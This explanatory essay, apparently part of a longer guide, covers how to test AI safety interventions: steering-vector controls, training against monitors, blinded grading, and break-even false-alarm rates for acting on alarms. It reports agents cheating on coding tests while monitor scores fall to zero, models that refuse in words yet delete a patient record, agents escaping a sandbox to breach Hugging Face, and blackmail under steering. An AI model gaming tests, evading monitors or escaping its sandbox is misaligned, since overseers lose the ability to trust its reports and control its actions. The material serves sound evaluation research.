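| Scenario and direction | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder, grading direction | 14 | 54 | 88 | 84 |
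| Murder, random direction | 54 | 66 | 72 | 36 |
| Leaking, grading direction | 34 | 72 | 88 | 92 |
| Leaking, random direction | 94 | 78 | 62 | 48 |

For murder, the grading direction moves the rate by 70 points from one end to the other, while the random direction lowers it at both ends, as general disruption might. For leaking, though, the random direction moves the rate in an almost perfectly straight line from 94% to 48%, so it passes the tests of strength and sign despite having no meaning. The bookshelf direction in GLM-5 also had opposite effects when its sign was reversed.

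A smooth response therefore shows that the behaviour is sensitive to the direction, but not that the direction represents what it is named after. The developer should run the controls at every strength and sign and compare whole curves. The commenter's test was quick and used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but one case is enough to show that a smooth curve isn't proof.

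In the forum study of cheating in Gemma 2-2B, the result of the sign test depended on the task. In the main scenario, the model has failed a coding task seven times and can fake a pass by setting a variable. It cheated in 26% of unsteered runs. Adding a direction for calm and confidence raised cheating to 44%, and subtracting it lowered cheating to 4%. In a second scenario, where the model could copy the answer from a file, it cheated in 46% of unsteered runs, 8% with the direction added and 0% with it subtracted. The direction fails the sign test there because cheating fell both ways. A developer who tested only the first scenario would have thought that adding the direction increases cheating across tasks.

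A working intervention can show an effect in only one direction, because a rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. If the office agent almost never acted without permission on easy tasks, pushing it toward "authorised" could barely lower that rate, though pushing it the other way might raise it a lot. The firm should therefore run the sign test on tasks with a mid-range rate, such as the stress set, where it is 40%.

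### Removing the direction

Adding a large enough vector may drag the model into behaviour that it would never reach by that path on its own. Removal tests whether the model depends on the direction in normal operation. For a direction w of length 1, the formula is

h ← h − (w·h)w.

This subtracts the activations' component along w, so the amount subtracted differs from token to token. With the activations (2, 1, −3) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the first example, removal gives (0.8, −0.6, −3) and lowers the probe's score from 2 to 0. As with steering, this drop follows directly from the arithmetic.

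In the Gemma 2-2B study, the researcher also trained probes to recognise cheating from the model's activations as it answered. Subtracting either of two probe directions from the activations during new answers had no consistent effect. In five of the six combinations of direction and test condition, the change was at most 10 percentage points according to both language models that judged the answers. With 30 to 50 runs per condition, the study could have missed a 20-point change in any single condition, but a large effect across all of them is unlikely.

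Another direction, which the researcher built from stories about agents acting with or without authorisation, did reduce cheating. In one scenario, subtracting it lowered cheating from 65% to 20%, and adding it raised cheating to 72%. The post explains the difference in results by saying that steering works and suppression doesn't. That explanation is doubtful, because steering with a negative sign is also a subtraction, and the researcher didn't try suppressing the directions that steered well. The origin of the directions explains the results at least as well, since the ineffective ones came from probes that predict cheating and the effective ones came from contrasts between stories.

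A third forum post proposes removal as a standard check. Its author extracted directions for refusal and sycophancy in four model families and tested whether each direction detects the behaviour, steers it and, when removed, suppresses it. In Gemma 2, removing the mean-difference direction for refusal raised refusals by 3 points, although the direction detected refusal well and steering along it worked. The author attributes this to an incidental difference between the two sets of texts, such as formality or length, that the mean difference also captured. After the author filtered out the largest source of variation within each class and recomputed the direction, removing the new direction cut refusals by 17 points.

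This qualifies the earlier advice to steer along the mean difference, which includes every difference between the two sets of texts, wanted or not.

The author turned the correction into a rule. It picks the plain direction if its cosine with the filtered one is at least 0.80, and the filtered one otherwise, then tests whether removing the chosen direction changes the behaviour as expected. Across 22 cases, the rule recovered all 17 directions whose removal had the expected effect and flagged the other five. The author set the 0.80 threshold on the same 22 cases, so this result is weaker than it looks, and the rule needs a test on new models and behaviours. The removal test doesn't depend on the threshold, and any developer with access to activations can run it.

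Experiments that remove a direction also need a random control. In the forum post about the monitoring probe, removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed it by only 2 percentage points.

A removal test doesn't show whether steering is worthwhile. If removing the direction has no effect, later layers may have rebuilt the information, or the model may have a second copy elsewhere. If removing it does have an effect, the direction may still be useless for improving behaviour, as Liu's direction for overthinking was.

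### Comparing the direction with a competing target

Even if a direction outperforms random and irrelevant directions, its effect varies with strength and sign, and removing it changes the agent's behavior, it may still control something broader than its name suggests. For example, the direction that the office firm calls "permission" might make the agent more hesitant about everything.

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested whether a vector built for one ethical theory makes a model apply that theory. One theory was Kantian deontology, under which an act is right or wrong depending on the principle behind it. The other was act utilitarianism, under which only the act's effects on people's well-being count. They used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To build each vector, they took a model's activations under an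 instruction to apply the theory and subtracted its activations under a neutral instruction. Then they steered the models with these vectors on new moral dilemmas, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

The control for the Kantian vector is the utilitarian one, which the same recipe produced from the same dilemmas. If Y_K(v_U) is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and so on, the specificity of the pair is

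½ [(Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)) + (Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K))].

Comparing the two vectors cancels out any effect they share equally. A random vector contains nothing of the instruction to apply a theory, so comparing the Kantian vector with a random one attributes all the effects of such an instruction to the Kantian vector.

The vectors were interchangeable. Xu and Sun decided beforehand that a specificity below 1/12, which is half a point on their scoring sheet, was too small to be useful. They tried three recipes at two strengths in each model, and the upper 95% limit on specificity was below two-thirds of that margin in every case. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the vector pairs produced the same answer word for word. This result doesn't depend on how the judge scores the answers.

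As with a side-effect limit, Xu and Sun can claim that any difference is small because the whole plausible range falls below their margin. They also needed evidence that the test could detect a specific effect. Instructing the models to apply one theory raised its score and lowered the other's, with a combined shift of 0.75 to 1. They also built vectors in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. At double length, each vector moved the answers toward its tone.

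This result occurred because most of each vector represents a request to apply an ethical theory, regardless of which one. The part that distinguishes the two theories accounts for only 5% to 8% of a vector's squared length. Steering along this part alone, with a larger push, achieved 25% to 40% of the instruction's effect before the quality of the answers declined. The test can therefore also help identify a better steering direction, though in this case the instruction remained far more effective.

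The main experiment used eight new dilemmas. For the most important comparison, two more sets brought the total to 32 and did not change the outcome. The scores are less reliable, because a second language model agreed only weakly with the first about how Kantian the answers were, although its scores led to the same conclusions. At larger strengths, two pairs of vectors in one model did reach the margin, but both vectors in each pair lowered the utilitarian score and differed only in how much.

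For the office agent, the engineers could build a competing direction from authorised tasks, some with serious consequences and some with trivial ones. Suppose steering along it cuts unauthorised actions in the stress set from 40% to 27%, while steering along the permission direction cuts them to 25%. The permission direction is 8 points better than random pushes but only 2 points better than the competing direction. The firm would then have found a way to make the agent generally cautious. That may be useful, but the agent will probably also ask needless questions in the many runs where it has permission.

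When a behaviour has no obvious competing explanation, one can look for everything that differs between the two sets of texts and test each difference separately. The commenter on the grading experiment noticed that its prompts varied both who grades the answer and whether the grade depends on correctness or on general quality. Changing the steering strength from −0.3 to +0.3 raised leaking from 38% to 92% along the part specific to correctness, but only from 82% to 90% along the part specific to machine grading. The name "automated grading" therefore describes the leaking result badly. This comparison is tentative because the only control was one random direction, which itself changed leaking by 46 points.

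### Does the reason matter if the intervention works?

To show that a given steering setting reduces unauthorised actions in a given model on given tasks, the firm needs only the comparisons and the side-effect check from its claim card. If steering cuts unauthorised actions from 40% to 25%, the firm gets the whole 15-point reduction whether it comes from the concept of permission, general caution or mild confusion. For this narrow claim, a developer could rightly object that the other tests are unnecessary.

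However, the firm will want to rely on the intervention beyond those tasks, and what it should expect there depends on why the intervention works. Suppose the next version of the agent tolerates pushes of this size without getting confused. The 7-point reduction that any push would have produced disappears, and the rate under steering is 32% instead of 25%. If the effect came from general caution, it may vanish once the firm tells the agent to stop asking so many questions.

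There is evidence that steering often transfers badly. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering vectors generally work less well on prompts unlike those used to build them. They transfer better when the model already behaves similarly in both settings. This is a problem for safety interventions, which aim to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered models along a probe for whether they recognise a test. This changed how readily they complied with harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. Knowing the mechanism would help the firm decide which changes are most likely to break the intervention, but it would still need to test again after a change.

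Testers sometimes use steering to suppress a model's awareness of being evaluated, so they can learn how it would behave in deployment. A higher blackmail rate under steering is evidence about deployment only if the steering worked by changing whether the model believes it is being tested. If steering with an unrelated direction, such as one for bookshelves, raises the rate as much, the testers have learned that steering can make the model resort to blackmail, but they still don't know how it would behave in deployment without steering.

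## Measuring the outcome without relying on the detector

To compare an intervention with its matched controls, the office firm has to count how often the agent misbehaves. When there is no intervention, the firm can easily estimate this from the number of alarms, because the probe already scores every run and its error rates are known. But if an intervention acts on whatever the probe reads, the number of alarms can fall while the agent keeps sending folders to outside addresses.

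### How steering lowers the number of alarms

Suppose the probe's scores for harmless runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores for unauthorised runs follow the same curve shifted up by 2.5. A threshold 1.64 above the harmless average then gives the 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection rate of the running example. As in the earlier steering example, the engineers subtract 1.5 times the probe's direction at every token, which lowers every score by 1.5.

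Suppose steering has no effect on what the agent does, so 100 of 1,000 runs still contain an unauthorised action. The probe now fires on only 26 of these and on about one harmless run. The firm would see alarms fall from 125 to 27, although just as many runs contained an unauthorised action as before.

The AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC. But at the old threshold, the probe now misses 74 unauthorised runs instead of 20.

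Reading the score at a later layer may not help. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so the shift persists unless later layers cancel it. A second probe trained on the same examples may well detect the shift.

Using the probe to evaluate blocking is circular in a different way. If the system blocks every call the probe flags, the rate of unauthorised actions measured with the probe is zero. In the running example, 20 of every 1,000 runs would still contain an unauthorised action that the probe missed. Similarly, if the agent has to rewrite its plan until a text monitor approves it, every final plan passes, including those the monitor wrongly approved.

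### Training against the detector's score

In the earlier training example, alarms fell from 125 to 10 per 1,000 runs. The firm might try to correct this figure for the probe's errors. If the error rates are still valid, the share of unauthorised runs is

(alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Before training, this gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%, which is correct. After training, it gives (1 − 5) / (80 − 5), or about −5%, which is impossible. At the old false-alarm rate, even a perfectly behaved agent should set off about 50 alarms in 1,000 runs. That rate must have changed, so the firm has no reason to trust the old detection rate either. Even a plausible result, such as the 1.3% the formula gives for 60 alarms, would depend on the assumption that training did not change either error rate.

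In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write code and penalised it according to one of three monitors, all of which had already passed a detection test. The model could cheat by passing the test it was shown without solving the problem. By the end of training, the monitors' scores were at or near their floor, but the cheating continued. With one monitor, three training runs that differed only in their random seed all ended with a median score of zero, yet the model cheated in 16%, 88% and 94% of its answers.

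The researchers could tell these outcomes apart because they also ran the code on hidden tests. They conclude that training against a monitor requires an "out-of-band behavioral check", a measurement of behaviour that doesn't rely on the monitor. They trained only one model, three times per monitor, in a setting where cheating is common. These runs show that a low score can accompany very different behaviour, but not how often this happens.

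### Replaying recorded failures

Developers can also test a block on recordings of past failures. This seems less circular because the failures really happened, but that depends on who decided what counted as a failure.

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Some models said they refused, then tried to delete the record anyway, which the researchers call safety drift. A rule-based scorer classified the models' words and actions from the logs. The researchers then reused the scorer's logic to simulate a block that checked each recorded tool call before it would have run. The simulated block flagged the unsafe call in every run with safety drift.

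The 100% isn't a detection rate in the usual sense, because the same scorer also labelled the actions. If the scorer misses some kind of unsafe call, runs with that call aren't counted as failures, so the simulated block isn't penalised for missing them. Yu and colleagues deny that they defined safety drift by the detector, since they identified failures from observable behaviour before replaying them. But that order doesn't make the two judgements independent. For that, people would have to label the runs without seeing the scorer's output.

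The replay does support the narrower claim that the recorded calls contain enough information for fairly simple rules to recognise these failures before any damage is done, so a block at that point is feasible. Yu and colleagues present the result as "validation of a control-point concept", not as a test of a deployed system.

It can't show that blocking would have prevented the harm, because nothing stopped the recorded agents and a blocked agent may try another way.

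There is also very little evidence about false alarms. The paper reports none on harmless cases, but its only harmless task was calculating an average profit, which each of the seven models attempted in two modes. Even if those 14 runs were independent, zero false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 19% (the 95% upper limit).

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of an incident in which the harm was better documented. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached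 Hugging Face.

Whether the breach happened doesn't depend on any monitor's judgement, so this is good evidence that the new system would have caught that incident early. It is weaker evidence about other incidents, because OpenAI expanded the system after this one, knowing what had happened. As with the simulated block, the recording can't show whether the response to the alert would have stopped the agents.

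### A drug trial in which the reading improved and more patients died

In the steering and training examples, the score fell while the behaviour continued. An intervention can also remove what the detector measures and still do harm. A well-known medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and the trial tested whether these drugs also prevent deaths.

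Doctors first tried the trial's drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them (75%), a heart recording showed that a drug suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the comparison, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. So judging by the heart recording, the treatment had already worked in every patient being compared.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of 10 months.

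| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The researchers stopped giving both drugs. In the final analysis, according to the research digest NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

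The heart recordings were accurate. The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them at first. But the drugs' other effects outweighed any benefit from suppressing the beats, and the researchers learned this only because they counted deaths.

Something similar could happen to the office agent. Suppose its probe detects when the agent recognises that it lacks permission. This recognition precedes many unauthorised actions, but it also sometimes makes the agent stop and ask. If steering removed the recognition, the score would correctly fall, but the agent might send out more folders because it no longer noticed that it should ask.

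The trial shows that suppressing a predictor can backfire, but not how often. Even within medicine, the 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the trial's results too broadly, to patients with heart conditions it didn't study.

### Recording what the agent did

The office firm already chose unauthorised actions, rather than the probe's score, as the outcome on its claim card. To count them, it needs records of the actions the agent executed and the state it left the system in. The agent's written replies are a poor substitute. When Yu and colleagues asked the seven models to delete the patient's record without first prompting them to reflect, six refused in words, but four of those six still committed a violation. The seventh didn't refuse in words and committed no violation.

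Actions need a precise definition too. In that task, Yu and colleagues define compliance as making no tool calls, so even opening the file would count as a violation. That rule may be sensible for a request to delete a medical record, but the office firm couldn't use it because its agent has to open files to do its job.

Tool logs record what the agent asked for, which isn't always what happened. An email can bounce, and a script can share a folder without calling the sharing tool. The engineers should compare the mail server's records and the folder permissions before and after each run. They should also count attempts separately from completed actions, because a block may leave the number of attempts unchanged, in which case the firm depends on the block working every time.

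The agent must not be able to alter these records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing to train its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include storing agents' transcripts where nobody can tamper with them, such as in write-once storage.

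Even a good outcome measure is an approximation. In the coding experiment, an answer counted as honest if it passed the visible test and the hidden ones. But *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* acknowledges that a program with enough memorised answers could pass them all without solving the problem.

### Graders who don't know which version they are judging

Logs don't always show whether an action was unauthorised. For example, if a user writes "make sure the client has everything", it is unclear whether the agent has permission to share a draft contract. A grader, either a person or a language model, has to judge such cases.

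The grader should see the user's instructions, the permissions in force and a list of what the agent changed, but shouldn't see the probe's scores or know whether the intervention was active. Suppose 10% of runs contain an unauthorised action with or without steering, but graders who expect steering to work miss one in five of these actions in the steered runs. They will report 8% with steering and 10% without, an improvement that comes entirely from the grading. The heart trial was double-blind, according to Veeva, a site that lists clinical trials, so neither the patients nor the doctors treating them knew who was receiving the drug.

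Graders may recognise the version even when its label is hidden, because a blocked call leaves an error message in the transcript and strong steering can make the agent's prose clumsy. Giving graders a list of changes instead of the transcript removes most of these clues. The firm can also ask graders to guess the version for runs with no unauthorised action. If the two versions are equally common and the guesses are right far more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

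Graders also shouldn't see the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. An intervention can change what the agent writes without changing what it does, and a well-argued justification may sway the grader. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines also call for hiding the chain of thought from automated graders during training, but the purpose there is to keep models from learning to evade monitoring of their reasoning. A grader's score feeds into the model's reward, so a grader that sees the reasoning can reward the model for how its reasoning looks.

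Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Developers should therefore inspect the exact text their graders receive.

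There is still a case for reading the chain of thought separately, since it may reveal a plan before the agent acts. But the chain of thought is likely to become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything out and how well they can control what they write. Based on these two indirect measures, the researchers expect the chain of thought to be harder to monitor in more capable models.

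### Agreement between two graders

A second grader should judge at least a sample of the same runs independently, and the firm should report how well the two agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose each grader classes 20 of 200 runs as unauthorised, and 15 of those runs are the same. They agree on 190 runs, or 95%. But two graders who each picked 20 runs at random would agree on about 82% (0.1² + 0.9²).

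Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders disagree on 10 of the 25 runs that at least one of them classed as unauthorised. A third person should decide these, because the estimated rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 12.5% depending on how they are classed.

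Graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes, which is likely if both are copies of one language model. At least one grader should be a person or a model from a different developer. Neither should be the text monitor that triggers the intervention, because if that monitor missed an unauthorised action, it will probably miss it again as a grader.

### Held-out detectors and human review

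A firm that trains against one detector can keep a second out of training and use it only for testing. If the first detector's score falls sharply and the second's barely moves, the training has probably changed the first detector's reading more than the agent's behaviour. However, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* cites earlier work in which models that evaded some probes also evaded probes they had not been trained against, so low scores on both detectors can't replace a count of what the agent did.

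A held-out detector also stops being independent if the developers use it to choose between models. If the firm trains 20 versions of the agent and releases the one with the lowest score on the held-out detector, it has selected for a low score on that detector too. It then needs a new measure to evaluate the version it chose.

People should read a random sample of runs from every version, including runs that the graders and detectors passed as harmless. Otherwise nobody will find the errors that all the automatic measures share. Suppose graders find an unauthorised action in 5 of 1,000 runs, and people then read 300 of the other 995. If they find three more, the graders have probably missed about ten altogether, so the true rate is nearer 1.5% than 0.5%. If they find none, the firm can be 95% confident that the graders missed an unauthorised action in fewer than 1% of the runs they passed,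 but that could still be up to nine runs, compared with the five the graders found.

Human readers can also find out why a number changed. In three training runs in the coding experiment, cheating hadn't become dominant, but many answers failed even the visible test. The researchers read 30 of these failures from each run to check whether the model had stopped producing sensible code. They classed 88 of the 90 as genuine attempts with bugs, so it is less likely that the lower rate of cheating came from a broken model.

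## Testing whether acting on an alarm makes things better

Once the office firm can count unauthorised actions without relying on its probe, it can test whether acting on the probe's alarms reduces those actions, and what harm this does. An alarm's value depends on the action it triggers and whether it comes early enough for that action to help. Because some alarms are false, it also depends on how the action affects runs that would have gone well.

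### Trying different actions from the same saved state

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues at the Australian science agency CSIRO compared different actions on simulated robot arms. Two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers' framework, RESCUE, saves the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps, then later restores a saved state and runs the task forward from there several times.

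In some of these branches, the robot continued without intervention. In others, it first followed a fixed recovery script in which the arm paused, in some cases lowered and released what it was holding, and pulled back before the model resumed control. The researchers recorded 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed, and generated 128,340 branches. The robot can succeed by continuing even from a state in a failed run, because the branches add small random disturbances to its movements.

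A state counted as recoverable if, by a deliberately cautious estimate, an action gave at least an even chance of finishing the task in the remaining time. On a harder version of the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures contained a state recoverable by continuing. When the recovery script was also available, 34 contained a recoverable state. In the other 32, neither action had an even chance from any saved state, so an earlier alarm wouldn't have helped without a better action to trigger.

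The chance to recover also tended to end early. In the 14 failures that were recoverable by continuing, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. With both actions available, the median for the 34 failures was step 64. One monitor, which fires when the arm has stopped making progress, raised its alarms in failing runs at step 133 on average.

The recovery script sometimes did worse than letting the model continue. When the researchers weakened the same model by adding a lot of noise to its movements, continuing could recover 51 of 87 failures, but the script could recover only 41. A developer therefore can't assume that a recovery action validated on one system will help on another.

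### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even if an action can rescue failing runs, the harm from false alarms may outweigh the benefit of the rescues. The break-even false-alarm rate is the rate above which acting on alarms is worse than never acting. We can calculate it for the office agent by measuring both harm and benefit in units of one restart.

Suppose a good run costs 0.8 units of time and computing and a bad run costs 1.0. After a bad run, the firm pays 1 unit to restart and tries again until a run goes well. With 10% bad runs and no alarms, the expected cost C of completing a task satisfies

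C = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (1.0 + 1 + C),

which gives C = 1.022.

Now suppose every alarm stops and restarts the run. Alarms come after 0.5 units in bad runs and 0.4 units in good ones. A correct alarm saves the rest of the bad run, which is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 units, but not the restart, which the firm would have needed anyway. A false alarm wastes the 0.4 units already spent and adds a restart and a new attempt, whereas the run would have used only 0.8 units in total if left alone. The loss is 0.4 + 1 + 1.022 − 0.8 = 1.622 units, more than three times what a correct alarm saves.

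Let p be the share of bad runs, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, s the saving from a correct alarm and L the loss from a false one. Acting on alarms breaks even when p·d·s = (1 − p)·f·L, so the break-even rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d·s/L.

For the office agent, the break-even false-alarm rate is (0.1/0.9) × 0.8 × 0.5/1.622, or 2.7%. The probe's false-alarm rate is 5%, so the firm would do better to ignore its alarms. In 1,000 runs, the 80 correct alarms save 40 units and the 45 false ones lose 73. Even a detector that caught every bad run at its start would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 6.8%.

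This calculation counts only the time lost to a leaked folder. Suppose each bad run that nobody prevents also causes 5 units of harm, which raises C to 1.578 and L to 2.178. If stopping always prevents the harm, a correct alarm saves 5.5 units, the break-even rate is about 22%, and the same 5% probe is well worth using. If stopping prevents the harm only half the time, a correct alarm saves 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 units, and the break-even rate is about 12%.

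It is hard to say whether a leaked folder is as bad as 5 restarts or 50, but the firm can calculate how much harm a bad run must do to justify using the 5% probe. The threshold is 0.44 units if stopping always works and 0.94 if it works half the time. Most firms would probably put the harm from a leak to an outside address above either figure. If a bad run does 5 units of harm, stopping needs to work in only about 15% of the bad runs the probe flags.

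The choice of action matters as much as the harm. If each alarm makes the agent ask the user, at a loss of 0.05 units per question, the 125 alarms in 1,000 runs lose about 6 units in total. Under the restart rule, the 45 false alarms lose 73 units.

The formula assumes that a new attempt is as likely to go well as any other run, which may be false. If the probe fires because a task legitimately involves an outside accountant, it will probably fire again after the restart, and the task may never finish. A confusing instruction that led to one unauthorised action may also lead to another. The firm should check this by restarting the same tasks several times.

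### Good detection scores, no gain from acting

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived this break-even formula for their robots, where a restart uses ten times the resources of a typical successful run. Even a perfect detector that fired at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2% with π0.5. The table shows how the no-progress monitor did on new runs after the researchers set its threshold to target 5% false alarms.

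| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Detection rate | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average alarm step in failing runs (of 220) | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, acting on this monitor's alarms added 0.08 restarts per completed task compared with never intervening (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14). A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run still going at step 168 added only 0.004, which could be due to chance.

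The researchers then compared verdicts across 15 combinations of monitor and test set. Under five common criteria for detection and timing, including three versions of the AUROC, the monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts. Yet none of the combinations did better than never intervening, as measured by the cost of completing a task.

Part of this contrast comes from weak detection criteria. Every failure in the data is a run that hit the 220-step limit, so a score that only counts steps reaches an AUROC of 1.000. The no-progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it was tested on only an early part of each run. The verdicts also overlap, since they reuse the same monitors and test sets. A monitor counted as better than never intervening only if its whole confidence interval was on the favourable side, so zero out of 15 doesn't mean that all 15 did harm.

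In the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, where failures were more common, acting on one monitor's alarms lowered costs in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of runs failed. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a restart cut their excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the two main test sets no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and action never raised an alarm on new runs.

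These results apply to failures that waste time and do no other damage. Alarms that weren't justified for these robots might well be justified for a real robot that could break something, or an office agent that could leak a folder. The researchers also used logs to calculate the time lost to restarting, instead of carrying out restarts.

### Rescued and disrupted runs in language-model agents

In language-model agents, an alarm often makes the agent reconsider rather than restart. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts, after each step, whether an agent will fail its task. The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three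 times per task.

The table gives the success rate without the critic, then with the best of four versions of the intervention. HotPotQA questions require combining several facts, GAIA tests general assistants, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.0% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
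| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The same critic made MiniMax far worse on two benchmarks and hardly affected GLM on HotPotQA. The only clear improvement was Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld, a benchmark not used to train the critic. MiniMax did worse partly because it often gave no answer. On HotPotQA, repeated interventions used up its steps, which raised the share of tasks without an answer from 3% to 46%.

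In one pass through 100 HotPotQA tasks with Qwen, intervention rescued 7 tasks that had failed without it and disrupted 11 that had succeeded. In one of the disrupted tasks, the agent immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo", the Cantonese slang term that means "ghost man" and refers to Westerners. After three warnings from the critic, it gave the Chinese characters instead of the requested English term.

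Vasudev and colleagues turn such counts into a rule. Let r be the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and q the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The success rate changes by p·r − (1 − p)·q, so intervention helps only if

p > q/(r + q).

In the Qwen example, r is 7/42, or 17%, and q is 11/58, or 19%. Intervention would help only if more than 53% of tasks failed without it, but 42% did.

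For these 100 tasks, the rule adds nothing to the count of 7 against 11. The rule would be more useful if the firm could measure r and q once and apply them to harder or easier tasks. But on ALFWorld, the same agent had a rescue rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so the firm needs to measure both rates again for each kind of task.

These counts also include luck. An agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next without any intervention, and comparing two runs would count this as a rescue. According to Vasudev and colleagues, always picking the better of two finished attempts would raise Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%, so outcomes appear to vary a lot between attempts. If intervention had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 11 would occur about half the time. MiniMax's 26-point drop is much stronger evidence of harm. To separate luck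 from disruption, the developer can run each task several times with and without intervention, or run it twice without intervention and count how many outcomes change.

The researchers recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. On ALFWorld, a 50-task pilot with Qwen gave a threshold of 82%. About 89% of tasks failed without intervention, which is above the threshold, so the rule correctly predicted a gain. The predicted gain was about 5 points, but undoing actions gained only 1 to 2 points on the full set of 202 tasks. Because the success rate is near 11%, each pass through 50 tasks has only about five successful runs from which to estimate the disruption rate. A pilot this small can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it can't reliably detect a change of a few points.

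Vasudev and colleagues also intervened at random steps. With Qwen on HotPotQA, intervening at random steps at the same rate as the critic reduced success from 57% to 49%, and intervening at the steps the critic chose reduced it to 51%. Using the critic to choose steps therefore made little difference, and most of the drop came from interrupting the agent at all. Even if the critic had interrupted only runs that would have failed, success would have risen by only 4 to 8 points across the three agents.

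Nearly all the disruption came from alarms at the very start, when the agent already had the right answer. Allowing interventions only after step 5 raised Qwen's success on HotPotQA to 53%. On ALFWorld, however, the same rule removed the benefit, so the best time to intervene also depends on the task. Success there was 4.3% when the system undid actions, and 5.8% both when it added warnings and when it didn't intervene.

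### When the same risk calls for different actions

A high risk of failure doesn't imply that intervening will help, because the task may already be impossible to save. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) tested this on ALFWorld by returning agents to an earlier point in a run and trying three actions from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%.

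No threshold on the risk score can separate these two groups, because they are mixed throughout its upper range. More accurate probabilities don't help either. Rescaling a confidence score so that its average error fell from 0.463 to 0.006 left the quality of the decisions unchanged, because it didn't change how the cases ranked.

Training the detector to predict the measured payoff from handing over, instead of whether the agent would fail, did help. With the same inputs and learning method, the average shortfall from the best action fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The office firm could likewise train a detector to predict how much asking the user would help, instead of how likely the agent is to overstep.

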